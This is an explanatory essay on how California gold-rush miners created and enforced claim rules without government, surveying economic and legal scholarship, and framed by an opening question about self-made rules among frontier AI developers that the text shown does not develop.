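# Self-made rules on lawless resource frontiers, and what they suggest about AI developers

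## What was lawless about the frontier, and what was the problem rules had to solve?

In the nineteenth century, gold miners in California, squatters on public land in the American Midwest and rival whaling crews at sea competed for valuable resources that were open to anyone who could reach them. No government was in a position to decide who got what, and each group made its own rules about ownership. Historians, lawyers and economists still argue about those rules because there are few other well-documented cases of armed competitors settling who owned what without a court or a police force.

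Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are racing for a very large prize under few binding rules. People therefore compare them with gold seekers and ask whether they too could make rules for themselves. How far the comparison holds depends on what the frontier was like, and California between 1848 and the early 1850s is the natural place to start.

### From one sawmill to a quarter of a million people

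On 24 January 1848 a carpenter named James Marshall found gold at Coloma, on the American River, in the water channel of a sawmill he was building for the landowner John Sutter. American troops had occupied California since 1846, during the war with Mexico. Nine days after the find, the United States and Mexico signed a peace treaty that made California American territory.

Sutter tried to keep the gold secret. In *The California Gold Rush*, the economist John Umbeck (1977) traces the leak to one of Sutter's teamsters, who bought whiskey with a nugget. San Francisco's newspapers ran short notices about the gold from March, but hardly anyone took them seriously. Then in mid-May Sam Brannan, who co-owned a store at Sutter's Fort and stood to gain from more customers, walked through San Francisco waving a bottle of gold dust and shouting the news. When Colonel Richard Mason, the military governor,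 reached the town on 20 June, nearly all its men had left. He toured the diggings in July, and in his *Official Report on the Gold Mines* he put the number of people working there at more than 4,000, over half of them Indians.

News of the gold spread slowly. The New York Herald carried the story on 19 August, and President Polk confirmed it to Congress in December, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Nearly 40,000 people then landed at San Francisco in 1849 alone. Umbeck gives a population of about 107,000 at the end of that year and 264,000 at the end of 1852. Other counts are lower. The 1850 federal census found 92,597 people, though it missed some and the records of several counties were lost. For 1852, Karen Clay and Gavin Wright's chapter in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012) cites a recorded figure of 223,856, excluding the Indian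 population. By either 1852 figure, the population had grown from a few thousand miners to more than 200,000 people in under five years.

### The missing law

Under Mexican rule, a person claimed a mine in California by filing a written request with a rough map, and kept the right to it by working the ground regularly. On 12 February 1848, nineteen days after Marshall's find, Mason abolished the Mexican laws and customs "relative to the denouncement of mines". A denouncement was the formal filing that gave a person title to a mine. Mason did not replace these laws, and he had neither the authority nor the staff to do so.

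Why Mason did it is a little unclear. Clay and Wright think he meant to protect landowners from strangers who might file for the minerals under their fields, and that he had not yet heard about the gold. Umbeck's dates leave open whether he had, since by his account Sutter sent a man to Mason on 5 February to ask for rights to the mill site. William Tecumseh Sherman, then Mason's lieutenant and later a Civil War general, remembered the visit as being in the spring. In *William Tecumseh Sherman and the Discovery of Gold*, he also recalled drafting the reply for Mason to sign. He wrote that California was still a Mexican province, so no American land law applied and Sutter could have no title, but that trespassers were unlikely to trouble him because there was no settlement within forty miles.

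American law offered the miners no more than Mexican law did after February. The gold lands belonged to the federal government, and in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jennison v. Kirk* (1878) Justice Field described them as unsurveyed and closed by law to settlement. Two acts passed on the same day in 1807 allowed the president to evict trespassers from public land and the government to lease mineral land for five years but not to sell it. Officials had tried leasing in the lead mines of Illinois, Iowa and Wisconsin, but by the 1830s miners and smelters there had largely stopped paying, and by 1848 the government had given up managing minerals on public land. Congress extended the revenue laws to California in March 1849, but violators were to go before a court in Louisiana or Oregon. It passed no mining statute that covered California until 1866.

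So every miner on public land was a trespasser. Sherman recalled Mason telling a group of them in July 1848 that "all of you here are trespassers", but that he would leave them alone because the country gained from the gold. Mason's report considered charging for the land, either through yearly licences of $100 to $1,000 for plots 100 yards square or, as he preferred, by auctioning parcels of 20 to 40 acres. He warned that under either plan it would be nearly impossible for years to keep intruders out.

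"Lawless" therefore has a narrower sense here than in Westerns, meaning that no usable law of mining existed. Murder and theft were crimes, at least on paper. But theft presupposes an owner, as Umbeck points out, and no statute gave the gold in the ground to anyone. Taking another man's bag of gold dust was theft, but as far as any court could have told, a man who started digging in another's hole was a trespasser just like the man already there.

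Almost nobody was available to enforce even the law that existed on paper. A soldier earned $7 a month, and Mason reckoned that a labourer at the mines made more in a day than double a soldier's monthly pay and allowances. The number of troops in California fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 during 1848. Mason had discharged some of them when the war ended, but many had deserted, including the soldiers who had escorted him and Sherman to the diggings and back. Rewards for deserters, from a fund of $40,000, achieved little. In October, five warships at Monterey could not land any men, because sailors deserted as soon as they stepped ashore. Umbeck also describes a jailer who tried to hand ten Indian prisoners over to the alcalde, the local magistrate. The alcalde had gone to the mines, and the jailer took the prisoners there to dig for him.

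One observer of these months wrote that among the mines "no authority but that of the strongest exists". Yet Mason heard of no thefts or robberies in the gold district, which surprised him because men carried thousands of dollars in gold. He had spent only a few days there and depended on what people told him, but Umbeck also found little violence for 1848 in diaries and early accounts, although nearly every miner carried a gun. Mason's explanation was abundance. He thought collisions over particular spots would be rare because for the present there was "room and enough for all".

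### Why one man with a pan was enough

The kind of gold mattered as much as the missing law. Rivers had worn gold out of veins high in the Sierra Nevada and dropped it lower down as placer gold, which is loose flakes and nuggets mixed with sand and gravel. Placer gold is much denser than the soil around it, so it sinks until it meets solid rock. Miners dug to that layer, which they called "pay dirt", with a pick and shovel. The first arrivals used only a knife to scrape gold out of crevices.

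To separate gold from dirt, a miner filled a tin pan about 18 inches across, held it under water and swirled it. The water carried off the light material and the gold stayed at the bottom. Miners also used a cradle, a wooden box on rockers with a sieve at its upper end and cleats nailed across its floor. One man dug, another carried the dirt to the sieve, a third poured water and a fourth rocked. The mud ran out at the foot and the gold lodged behind the cleats. Two men with a cradle could wash around 300 pans' worth a day, roughly three times what they could wash with pans. Mason reported that parties of four averaged $100 a day at the lower mines. Sherman's figure was lower, about $16 a man per day, but that was still more than a soldier earned in two months.

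"No capital is required to obtain this gold", Mason told Washington. Anyone who could get to California could work a placer. Lode gold is locked in rock, and the price of the machinery needed to crush the rock limits how many people can mine it. The legal historian Andrea McDowell, in her chapter of the Cole and Ostrom volume, thinks that a gold rush is possible anywhere people can extract gold near the surface with simple, affordable tools.

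### Owning ground without a law of ownership

Economists call a resource open access when nobody can be kept from using it. The diggings of 1848 came very close to this. In May a California newspaper reported that people gathered all they could "without regard to claims". In October the writer Walter Colton watched a man strike gold while digging a hole for a tent pole. Within moments some forty picks were at work around the man, who had no better right to the spot than anyone else.

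He lacked a property right, which Umbeck defines without mentioning the state. The core of Umbeck's definition is the power to exclude other people. You have a right to a piece of ground if you can expect your decision about its use to prevail. Sutter's experience shows how such an expectation can exist without legal title, and how it can vanish. He made an agreement with the Indians near the mill, promising them $200 a year in goods, and on that basis he and Marshall asked miners for up to half their gold. Miners did pay something, but the demand fell to a third, and it ended in the summer of 1848 when a party from Oregon refused to pay at all. At the same time, Mason found, people were leaving alone a rich bank of gravel beside the mill out of respect for Sutter, though he claimed no right to it.

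Without police, rules of this sort can rest on a convention or a norm. A convention is a rule that each person follows because doing so benefits them when others follow it too. Driving on the right is a convention, since nobody gains by being the only driver on the left. A norm, such as the rule against pushing into a queue, depends on approval, disapproval or informal punishment. The gravel bank rule looks more like a norm, since anyone who dug there would have gained gold and lost only the neighbours' good opinion. The difference matters in practice because a norm, unlike a convention, fails once nobody bothers to punish those who break it.

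An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Miners imposed such costs on one another just by arriving.

### How a rich field can make nobody better off

If n miners work a hypothetical gravel bar, each takes out an average of 20 − 0.02n dollars' worth of gold a day, so more miners mean less gold for each. Any of them could earn $4 a day in another job. The bar's surplus, which economists call its rent, is the value of the gold the miners extract minus the wages they give up to be there.

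| Miners on the bar | Gold per miner | Total gold | Wages given up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $16 | $3,200 | $800 | $2,400 |
| 400 | $12 | $4,800 | $1,600 | $3,200 |
| 600 | $8 | $4,800 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 800 | $4 | $3,200 | $3,200 | $0 |

A single owner would admit 400 miners. With n miners, the gold is worth 20n − 0.02n² dollars a day, so one more miner adds about 20 − 0.04n dollars, which falls to the $4 wage at n = 400. The owner would gain $3,200 a day after wages.

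With open access, nobody stops a 401st miner from joining the bar, where he can earn $11.98 a day instead of $4 elsewhere. But his arrival raises the total gold dug by only $3.98 a day. The other $8 is gold the 400 miners already there would have found, two cents' worth each, and he has no reason to count their loss. More miners join for much the same reason until there are 800, each earning only what an ordinary job would pay. The gain from mining over ordinary work is then gone, a loss economists call rent dissipation. Each miner made a sensible choice, but together the 800 dig up $1,600 a day less than 400 would.

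Umbeck took the general form of this argument from the economist Steven Cheung and also concluded from it that open access wastes more on richer ground. If the average take were instead 28 − 0.02n, an owner would admit 600 miners and gain $7,200 a day, while an open bar would fill up with 1,200 miners and again yield no gain.

Real miners wasted effort in ways the arithmetic leaves out. Umbeck describes companies formed by discharged soldiers, who shared the cost of food and horses while each man kept whatever gold he dug. Nobody could keep his companions out of a good spot, so the men spied on one another and hid their finds, and four or five would crowd into a circle six feet across.

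Miners' earnings fit the theory fairly well. *Migrating to Riches?* (Clay and Jones 2008) used census data from 1850 and 1852 and found that miners' economic gains were generally small or even zero. This is weaker support than it looks, because the census would show much the same result if men had simply overrated their chances. The example also assumes that the gold and the methods are fixed. Clay and Wright accept that parts of the history fit the picture of wasteful haste, but they put more weight on the new deposits and better tools that the same scramble produced, and on the mining industry that grew out of it. The model fits best where miners crowded onto ground that everyone already knew about.

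A rule that kept some people off the bar could recover the lost gain, but miners would have to agree on who got which piece of ground and then catch those who ignored the agreement. Umbeck reasons that both costs rise with the value of the ground, because people bargain harder over richer ground and cheats stand to win more. His prediction that property rights appear once a resource becomes valuable enough therefore depends on his explicit assumption that these costs rise more slowly than the gains. In 1848 miners hardly needed such rules. The known goldfields spread from the area around one mill to more than 10,000 square miles in six months, and a miner who disliked the crowd could walk upstream. By the summer of 1849, thousands of newcomers might descend on a stretch that four or five men had been working, and the ground upstream was filling up too.

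## How did gold miners make and enforce claims?

Miners dealt with the crowding by dividing the ground into claims. A claim was a piece of ground that other miners agreed one person could work, as long as he met certain conditions. The system grew up unplanned in 1848, before any camp had met to vote on it, and it reached some diggings well before others.

Walter Colton, who saw the rush on the tent-pole hole that year, also told of a Mexican miner who struck rich ground. Four New York volunteers then attacked it from both sides and dug him out. Another miner remembered that a man hardly minded a neighbour who left him "room to swing a pick". But in her chapter for Cole and Ostrom, McDowell also found that some holes already had owners in 1848. Around July, the Mormon miner Robert Petch and his partner opened a hole on their last day in the mines, took out $398 and sold the right to it for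 $150. The buyer must have expected other miners to leave him alone.

By 1849 miners across much of the gold country took a pick or shovel left in a hole as a sign that its digger was coming back, and they kept out. Felix Wierzbicki, who described the custom that September, wrote that miners left each man four to ten feet, depending on how rich and how crowded the ground was, and that they had adopted the rule "by silent consent of all". McDowell compares the right to a customer's hold on an armchair in a busy café, where a coat on the seat will keep it during a trip to the counter but not for the whole afternoon. No source explains how the custom started. McDowell suspects that it honoured the work already done, since in some places a miner had to dig 12 feet before he reached gold, and hardly anyone would accept a rule that let a stranger take over the hole at that point.

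Some miners tried sharing the gold instead of dividing the ground. According to Umbeck, the most common agreement by the beginning of 1849 was for two to four men to work one cradle and split the gold evenly. The exception was nuggets of more than half an ounce, which the finder kept, probably because they were so easy to hide. Larger groups found sharing harder. On the Middle Fork of the American River, where at least 1,500 men were working in the summer of 1850, miners had at first divided the gold every day, leaving out anyone who had been drunk or absent. This caused bad feeling, and they switched to claims fifteen feet wide along the river front.

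### The miners' meeting

In an interview that Umbeck reprints, one of the original forty-niners described how a camp got its first rules. Within a week of the strike, fifteen or twenty men were working along the creek, each on a spot he had picked. As the holes widened, two of them came close together, and one miner thought the other was on his ground. After a few days of talk, his friends invited everyone in the camp, by then fifty or more people, to a meeting that evening. The miners elected a chairman, decided how large an area their decisions would cover (about three miles by two) and fixed the size of a claim. An area with common rules like these was a mining district, and the written rules were its mining code.

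Miners settled the terms of all of the nearly 200 codes that Umbeck collected by majority vote, and a man did not need a claim to vote. Clay and Wright's chapter in the Cole and Ostrom volume mentions only one well-documented exception, a lode-mining district that in 1863 barred men without claims from future meetings. *Mining Camps* (1885), Shinn's early history that reproduces dozens of codes, has what looks like another. In August 1853 the miners of Brown's Valley gave each claim one vote, which its owner or an agent could cast, and declared forfeit any claim that nobody represented.

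Elsewhere, open voting let later arrivals overrule the first ones. On one river bar, the first miners had staked generous claims that filled the whole bar. Reports of a rich strike then drew a large crowd of newcomers, who called a meeting, outvoted the holders and cut claims to forty feet. They listed every miner by date of arrival and let the men choose claims in that order until none remained. The early miners therefore still chose first and lost only what they held beyond forty feet, while many of the newcomers who had voted for the change got nothing. Umbeck found no other case in which outsiders outnumbered a whole district.

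Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 1848. Shinn writes that some of the first miners tried to control a large tract and rent it out, and that newcomers paid briefly, then used their majority to end the rents and set claim sizes. McCurdy (1976), in *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866*, also attributes the codes' limits on claim holders to these attempts, but he quotes Shinn's wording, so his account is probably not independent evidence. Clay and Wright reach a similar view from how the meetings worked. They reason that if men without claims could vote, holders could win their support only by promising not to keep the whole district permanently. They admit that nobody can now reconstruct the politics of those meetings.

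### Six clauses from Jackass Gulch

Jackass Gulch was a very rich ravine five miles from the town of Sonora, and its miners managed with a code of six clauses.

The first clause allowed each person one claim "by virtue of occupation", meaning by taking the ground and using it, and capped it at 100 feet square. The second required a miner who bought a claim to have a bill of sale, and two people with no stake in the matter had to certify the signature and the price. Such a rule made it harder to stage the sham sales that McDowell describes in other camps, where friends staked extra ground and pretended to sell it to one another. The third sent disputes to a jury of five.

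Many gulches were dry for months, so the fourth clause let a holder leave his claim idle until there was enough water to work it, if he posted a notice on the ground and renewed it every ten days. Once the water came, the fifth clause took the claim from any holder who was away for five days, unless he had been sick, had an accident or had some other "reasonable excuse". Most codes had some form of this work requirement. The sixth clause applied the rules to Jackass and Soldier gulches and the streams that fed them.

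Umbeck presents this code as typical of the end of 1849. He took the text from Shinn, who dates it in *Mining Camps* to after 1851 and adds that the gulch's first laws were unwritten and allowed claims only ten feet square. Shinn's date looks more likely. McDowell found that the earliest codes set claims of roughly ten to fifteen feet a side, and a claim 100 feet square covers a hundred times the area of a ten-foot one. A ten-foot square in the gulch had often yielded $10,000 from the surface dirt alone, so miners could hand out such large claims only once the best gold was gone.

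Suppose a miner named Hale arrives in September and finds an empty stretch of the gulch. He measures 100 feet each way, drives in his stakes and puts up a notice with his name on it. There is no water yet, so the camp requires only that he put up a fresh notice every ten days. In October a neighbour starts digging across his line. Five miners hear both men, measure from the stakes and tell the neighbour to move back.

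The rains come in late November, and the five-day rule now applies. On 3 December Hale goes off to try a ravine he has heard about. He returns on 9 December to find a stranger named Burke in his hole. Hale tells the jury that he was there first, and Burke does not deny it. But Clay and Wright point out that a miner who wanted ground back also had to show that he had kept the district's work rules. The jury asks whether there was water, how long Hale was away and why. If the jurors do not think that looking for a better claim is a reasonable excuse, Burke keeps the ground. If Hale had been in bed with a fever, Burke would have had to leave.

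Burke had jumped the claim, meaning he had taken over ground that another man held. The codes allowed this once the holder had stopped working the claim, though the phrase now suggests theft. Clay and Wright think jumping was the most common way to get a claim. Most claims turned out to be poor, and miners worked them just long enough to find that out before moving on. The rules therefore had to cover how claims changed hands as well as who held them.

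Economists disagree about how secure this left claim holders. Umbeck argues that the codes created real property rights. As evidence, he cites the hundreds of thousands of dollars that miners spent on ditches and sluices, the long troughs in which they washed gravel, and the thousands that buyers paid for the richer claims. Some of the ditches and sluices earned nothing for months or even years. Clay and Wright (2004) argue in *Order Without Law?* that the codes gave jumpers' rights as much attention as holders' rights, which resulted in chronic insecurity and litigation. Both views can be right, because a miner was secure enough to invest only while he worked his claim steadily, and the courts often had to decide what counted as work and what excused its absence.

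### What fifty-two codes can show

Clay and Wright gathered the surviving codes of 147 districts from 1849 to 1880, about 30 per cent of all the codes by their estimate. They looked most closely at the 52 from 1850 to 1852 and tallied what each one covered.

| Subject of the rule | Codes that include it (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a person may hold by occupation | 47 |
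| Work requirement | 42 |
| A recorder to register claims | 42 |
| Sale or transfer | 36 |
| Marking a claim | 30 |
| Settling disputes | 24 |
| Boundaries of the district | 9 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Calling meetings | 2 |
| Changing the rules | 1 |

Miners evidently cared most about how much a man could hold and what he had to do to keep it. Fewer than half of the codes have a procedure for disputes, but the other camps may have had unwritten ones. Clay and Wright think miners wrote the early codes as additions to customs everybody already knew. Some codes mention work or recording requirements without stating them, and judges in mining cases relied on the "customs and usages of miners" as well as on written regulations.

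The count in the last row is misleading. Only one code had a rule for changing the rules, but miners often changed them anyway, evidently believing that a majority that could make a rule could also repeal it. In December 1850 the Gold Mountain district let holders leave their ground without tools or work until the following April. Within a year its miners had voted for much stricter terms. Each claim needed a centre stake two feet long, driven at least halfway into the ground, and a holder who failed to record a claim in time lost it. In 1853 a meeting at Jamestown repealed "all previous laws, of every sort whatever".

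The surviving codes are also not a random sample. Some camps never wrote their rules down, and most of the early written codes burned in mining-town fires. According to an 1868 government report, Dutch Flat was the only mining town that had never burned down. Kanazawa's *Efficiency and/or Fairness?* examines 64 placer-camp codes from 1850 to 1857, only two of them from 1850. Two-thirds of Umbeck's codes date from after the rush. These codes are a fair guide to what miners wrote down from 1851 onwards, but they are weak evidence about 1849, when the meetings began, and no evidence of how faithfully miners kept the rules.

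Claim books are a better check on that, although the ones historians have counted come from further north and a decade later. Limbaugh (2022), in *Mining Camp Democracy*, examined the records of two gold camps of the 1860s, Bannack in Montana and Boise Basin in Idaho. The recorder, an officer who registered claims for a fee, knew before almost anybody else where prospectors were staking. At Boise Basin the average miner held 1.5 claims and the average recorder 23. Around Bannack the averages were 3.5 and 21. One Montana recorder, Leonard Gridley, held claims on 113 lodes in a single district, where the usual rule had been one claim per man. That rule was loosening, so some of his claims may have been lawful, but no ordinary miner could have collected so many.

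California miners evaded the one-claim rule too. Companies staked extra ground in the names of partners who did not exist, and at Warren Hill the recorder had to refuse claims for absent partners unless somebody swore that they were real. Other evasions did little harm. An employer who already held his limit might buy a second claim in the name of a man he hired to work it. The hired man could have declared himself the owner, but he seldom did, because he preferred six dollars a day to the uncertain income from a claim.

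### Neighbours, arbitrators and crowds

A stake and a written notice could not stop a determined claim jumper, so some notices added a threat. One miner claimed fifty feet under Clear Creek district law "backed up by shotgun amendments". But a holder's main protection was his neighbours. Umbeck found that other miners would help a man drive off jumpers as long as he had kept the rules. If he had not, they treated his ground as open and left him to face the jumper alone. This punishment took little effort, because the neighbours only had to stay out of the dispute. Helping a holder who had kept the rules took time and could lead to a fight, and scholars disagree about why armed men did it.

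Most camps tried arbitration first. At Sawmill Flat each side chose two men with no interest in the case, and those four chose a fifth. Brown's Flat had an elected committee of three, which appointed five arbitrators and heard appeals from dissatisfied parties. At Chinese Camp an elected alcalde charged three dollars, plus a dollar for every mile he travelled, to decide a claim. At Montezuma, if a man refused to name his arbitrators, the other side's two and the recorder decided the case without him.

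French Camp's laws of 1856 went further. If the loser did not accept the decision, the miners would "assemble, and compel said party to recognize the umpire's decision". Miners in other camps also backed their arbitrators as a group, whether or not the rule was written down. Limbaugh, citing Clay and Wright's research, reports that codes that did not provide for miners to enforce them together were ineffective or fell out of use.

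From 1851, miners with money and patience could also ask a state court to enforce a camp's rules. California's Civil Practice Act of that year required judges in mining cases to admit local customs and regulations as evidence and to decide by them, unless they conflicted with state law.

These methods suited two men arguing over a boundary but worked less well on the rivers, where companies built dams to get at the gold in the riverbed. A dam could flood the company upstream. Kanazawa describes two meetings in July 1851 that tried to deal with this problem. Companies on the Mokelumne agreed on arbitrators and, if necessary, a jury, but gave them no principle to decide by. Seventeen days later, miners at Mormon Island on the American River adopted the principle that a company whose dam flooded an existing claim owed damages to the claim's holders. River projects still produced a great deal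 of litigation, which McDowell attributes partly to the larger sums and greater number of people involved.

### Invented or borrowed?

Lawyers of the time doubted that Californians had invented much of this. Henry Halleck wrote in 1860 that the miners had taken their two main principles, title by discovery and the duty to keep working the ground, from Spanish and Mexican mining law. Gregory Yale, in an 1867 treatise, called the forfeiture of unworked claims "precisely the principle of the *Ordenanzas de Mineria*", the Spanish crown's mining ordinances. Few Mexicans took part in the early meetings, but Clay and Wright suggest that their ideas may still have been influential, because they knew more about mining than most of the men who outvoted them.

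The resemblance is close, but American settlers had similar habits of their own. English and American common law had long favoured the first possessor. The Preemption Act of 1841 gave squatters on public farmland a right to buy family-sized plots if they settled and improved them, and people in California often compared mining claims to this right. But a squatter who met the conditions ended up owning his farm, whereas a miner kept his claim only as long as he kept meeting its conditions.

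McDowell doubts that the miners needed either tradition. She points to modern gold rushes among people who had never heard of California's codes. In the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s, the anthropologist David Cleary found that men without machinery held claims of about five metres by five. Holders could lose claims they did not work. The discoverer of a site collected around 10 per cent of what the early arrivals dug, until later arrivals refused to pay and everybody else stopped too, much as had happened to Sutter. In Benin, owners lost the right to a mine shaft when they abandoned it. McDowell concludes that gold near the surface produces this kind of claim whatever the culture. Her cases show that Californians could have arrived at the rule without Mexican help, but not that they did. She concedes that scholars have studied very few of the hundreds of gold rushes of the past century.

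The work requirement has too many possible sources for anyone to settle where it came from, but other parts of the system are easier to trace. The alcalde was a Mexican official. Miners at Yorktown, Chinese Camp and Columbia elected one because, as Shinn explains of the first American miners, they knew the office and believed they had no legal right to elect any other. The written code and the majority vote came from elsewhere. Brazilian miners never wrote their rules down, while the Americans did so almost as a matter of course. Shinn goes too far when he traces the meetings back to the folk assemblies of the ancient Germans and credits them to racial genius, but the codes do show habits that people brought from home. The leaders of Springfield, a few miles from Jackass Gulch, were New Englanders who had grown up with town meetings, and in 1852 their camp adopted sixteen articles, with a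 standing committee, sworn arbitrators and a register that every claim owner had to sign.

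## Why did armed rivals keep to the rules?

A miner who left another man's rich claim alone gave up gold he might have taken, and one who helped drive off a claim jumper risked a fight over gold he would never own. Nearly all the miners carried guns, yet Americans in the diggings hardly ever fought one another over claims.

Scholars have explained this in four ways. John Umbeck thinks the rules gave each man about what he could have won by fighting. Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson credit ideas of fairness that Americans brought with them. Andrea McDowell thinks men stayed off a claim because they expected its holder to refuse to give it up. Karen Clay and Gavin Wright think miners expected to take over other people's claims as well as hold their own, and wanted rules for both.

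### The fight that nobody needed to have

Umbeck argued in a 1977 article that people with scarce resources and no government can divide them only by agreeing or by fighting. He developed the idea in a 1981 book, which McDowell summarises in her chapter for Cole and Ostrom. A miner could spend his time digging or taking ground from his neighbours. He would gain by pushing his boundary outwards until the next few feet were worth less than the digging time he lost in winning them. His neighbours would do the same, so the boundaries would settle where nobody gained by pushing further, an idea summed up in the title of Umbeck's *Might Makes Rights* (1997). Rational miners could foresee this division, so they wrote it into a code without fighting.

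Suppose two equally strong miners want the same 40 feet of creek bank, and two days of scuffling would leave them with 20 feet each. If a day's digging is worth $16, agreeing on 20 feet at the start saves each man $32. But if one is strong enough to take 30 feet, he will refuse an equal split whenever the extra 10 feet are worth more than the $32.

Majority voting fits the same logic. Umbeck reasoned that if miners were about equally good at shooting each other, the larger side would have won any battle, so a show of hands settled the dispute the same way without a fight. He explained the work requirement similarly, arguing that a camp needed enough men on the spot to protect one another's claims.

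Umbeck also predicted that miners would make rules only once the ground was valuable enough to justify the effort. Some of that effort is fixed, since the camp has to hold a meeting even if the ground is worthless. Suppose the meeting costs $300, and bargaining and enforcement cost another quarter of what the ground is worth. Dividing ground worth $200 would cost $350, so the miners wouldn't do it. The agreement breaks even at $400, and on ground worth $1,000 the camp gains $450.

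Accounts from 1849 and 1850 largely fit this pattern. Around Nevada City, the first party into a ravine generally had it to itself until the population grew, and then a meeting gave each miner a claim thirty feet square. On another creek, "rows and altercations about boundaries" ended when the miners unanimously agreed on tiny claims. On Wood's Creek, a miner who had seen no division of the ground in 1848 later found men marking it off with tape measures. But Umbeck was looking for explicit agreements, and some miners had property before they had contracts. Robert Petch, for example, sold the right to his hole in the summer of 1848.

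Zerbe and Anderson object that the fighting in Umbeck's theory never happened. This objection is weak on its own, because Umbeck thinks miners made rules to avoid fighting. McDowell's objection is stronger. Umbeck's boundary depends on comparing an hour of digging with an hour of fighting, but a man who fights an armed neighbour risks his life, which he cannot weigh against an hour's gold. Without that comparison, she argues, economic reasoning cannot predict which rules miners will adopt, because many different systems would have worked equally well.

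Some of what miners did also fits badly with rule by force. The newcomers who outvoted the first miners on the river bar could have taken all the ground or drawn lots for it, but they let the earliest arrivals choose first. A man in bed with a fever could not fight for his claim, yet the codes of Jackass Gulch and of the Kelsey district excused his absence. A defender of Umbeck could reply that any miner might fall ill and that armed neighbours would defend his claim, but would then have to explain why they would do so.

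Clay and Wright, in their chapter for Cole and Ostrom, object to the word "contract" because a contract binds only the people who sign it, while a mining code bound every miner in the district, including men who arrived months later and had agreed to nothing. Umbeck's theory therefore fits a camp's founders better than the newcomers who kept arriving during the rush.

### Shared ideas of fairness

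*Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions* (Zerbe and Anderson, 2001) argues that newcomers accepted the codes because the founders had based them on ideas that nearly everybody already held: individualism, equality, respect for property and the belief that reward should match work. These ideas served as focal points, which are solutions that people settle on because each expects the others to think of them too. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, for example, might both go to the big clock. Fifty men could divide a creek by lot, by auction or by the size of each party, but if most of them thought first of "first come, first served" and small equal claims, they could agree in an evening. The miners also knew how to hold an election and seat a jury.

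This gives the neighbours a reason to help, because they are defending rules they believe in. Miners did sometimes talk and act that way, especially towards men who seemed to be taking too much. In the summer of 1850 a meeting at Murphy's Diggings voted that nobody could hold more than one claim, and a local newspaper warned absent holders to get back before somebody jumped their claims. In 1852 the miners of Spring Valley urged others not to approve new claims by men who "already have enough", for fear of creating a mining aristocracy. A miner named Pringle Shaw wrote, half in jest, that he and his partner chose to jump one particular claim because everyone knew its holder had three or four, and they were fairly confident of keeping it. If they had judged their neighbours correctly, the safety of a man's claim depended on his reputation for fairness.

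McDowell thinks fairness is too vague to explain the system. People in the eastern states thought it fair that an owner could buy as much land as he liked and leave it idle, yet miners from the same country adopted a very different rule. Politicians in Washington, who shared the miners' ideals, considered a third approach in 1849, when the Senate debated selling California's mineral land outright in lots of at least two acres. Senator Thomas Hart Benton called this unworkable because the gold lay so irregularly that mining was more like hunting than farming, and a hunter needs a permit rather than a deed. A year later, several senators rejected a sale because the rich would end up with the land, which is close to the argument at Spring Valley. Equality was therefore a reason to reject some options, even if it was not enough to settle on one.

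McDowell also suspects that the seemingly ideological passages in the miners' letters were mostly description. Wages were so high, and the surface gold so easy to reach, that a rich man could do little with his money and had to dig like everyone else. One guidebook of 1849 reported that "every man must black his own boots". The custom was also older than the meetings, and later miners almost never gave reasons for it.

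Kanazawa proposes a way to tell whether miners capped claims for fairness or for efficiency. If a code capped claims below the size a crew needed to work efficiently, its miners were giving up gold for the sake of equal shares. But many codes let men buy extra claims and pool them with partners, so a company could work much more ground than the limit for one man. He also finds that teams were digging most of the gold from early in the rush. A low cap is therefore weaker evidence that miners valued equality than it seems, unless the same code also blocked purchases, as the one at Murphy's Diggings did.

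### The holder stands firm, the newcomer gives way

A rule might also survive without anybody's approval. *Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) describes an unwritten rule about driftwood in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. Whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after high tide could take the wood he wanted. He marked a pile as his by putting two stones on top, and lost his right to it if he left it there for two more high tides. Mining claims likewise went to the first comer, carried a marker and had a time limit.

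Sugden, an economist, thinks such rules can last because breaking them starts a fight in which each side could lose more than it could win. Economists call this a hawk-dove game. Take Hale and Burke, the invented miners of Jackass Gulch, but this time Hale is at work in his hole when Burke walks up. Suppose the ground is worth 10 to either man and the loser of a fight loses 30. If Burke attacks and Hale resists, Burke is as likely to lose 30 as to gain 10, so he loses 10 on average. If he walks on, he loses nothing, so he will walk on as long as he expects Hale to resist. As long as Hale expects him to walk on, Hale does best to stay and keep the 10. The rule can hold even if neither man thinks jumping a claim is wrong and nobody punishes jumpers.

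If the ground is worth 40 instead, Burke's even chance of winning gives him an expected gain of 20, and his even chance of losing gives him an expected loss of 15. He therefore expects to gain 5 by attacking, and the convention fails. Between evenly matched men, it holds only while the loss from a defeat is greater than the value of the ground.

That would make the richest ground the most dangerous, so a miner there would need some other protection. In California, two things could have provided it. If neighbours back Hale, Burke is less likely to win. If there is decent ground nearby, Burke gives up the chance to work it by fighting, at least if we assume that he would be too badly hurt to use it if he lost and wouldn't need it if he won.

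| Situation | Ground worth | Burke's chance of winning | If he fights | If he walks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ground | 10 | 1 in 2 | −10 | 0 |
| Rich ground | 40 | 1 in 2 | +5 | 0 |
| Rich ground, neighbours back Hale | 40 | 1 in 4 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Rich ground, other ground nearby worth 8 | 40 | 1 in 2 | +5 | 8 |

The convention is also better for both men than having no rule. Suppose that neither man knows who should give way, and that they split ordinary ground if both hold back. In equilibrium, each man chooses to fight a third of the time, so they come to blows in one meeting in nine, and each gets an average payoff of about 3.3. With the convention, a man who is the holder half the time and the newcomer otherwise averages 5 and never fights.

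This reasoning has a weak point, because once Burke has attacked, Hale too expects to lose 10 by fighting and nothing by leaving. Burke would attack if he were sure that Hale would work this out and leave. The rule therefore holds only if newcomers believe that holders will resist even when they would do better to leave. McDowell (2004), in *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines*, concluded from eyewitness accounts that newcomers did believe this. On her reading, the system was stable because miners could reasonably predict that other holders would stand up for their rights, and norms contributed little.

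The disputes miners had are good evidence for her view. Miners seldom argued about whether an occupied claim belonged to its occupier. Most quarrels were between neighbours, often over a boundary, where the convention of deferring to the occupier gives no guidance because each man thinks he is the occupier. Arbitrators decided who was right, and McDowell found that losers accepted the decision without anyone having to enforce it.

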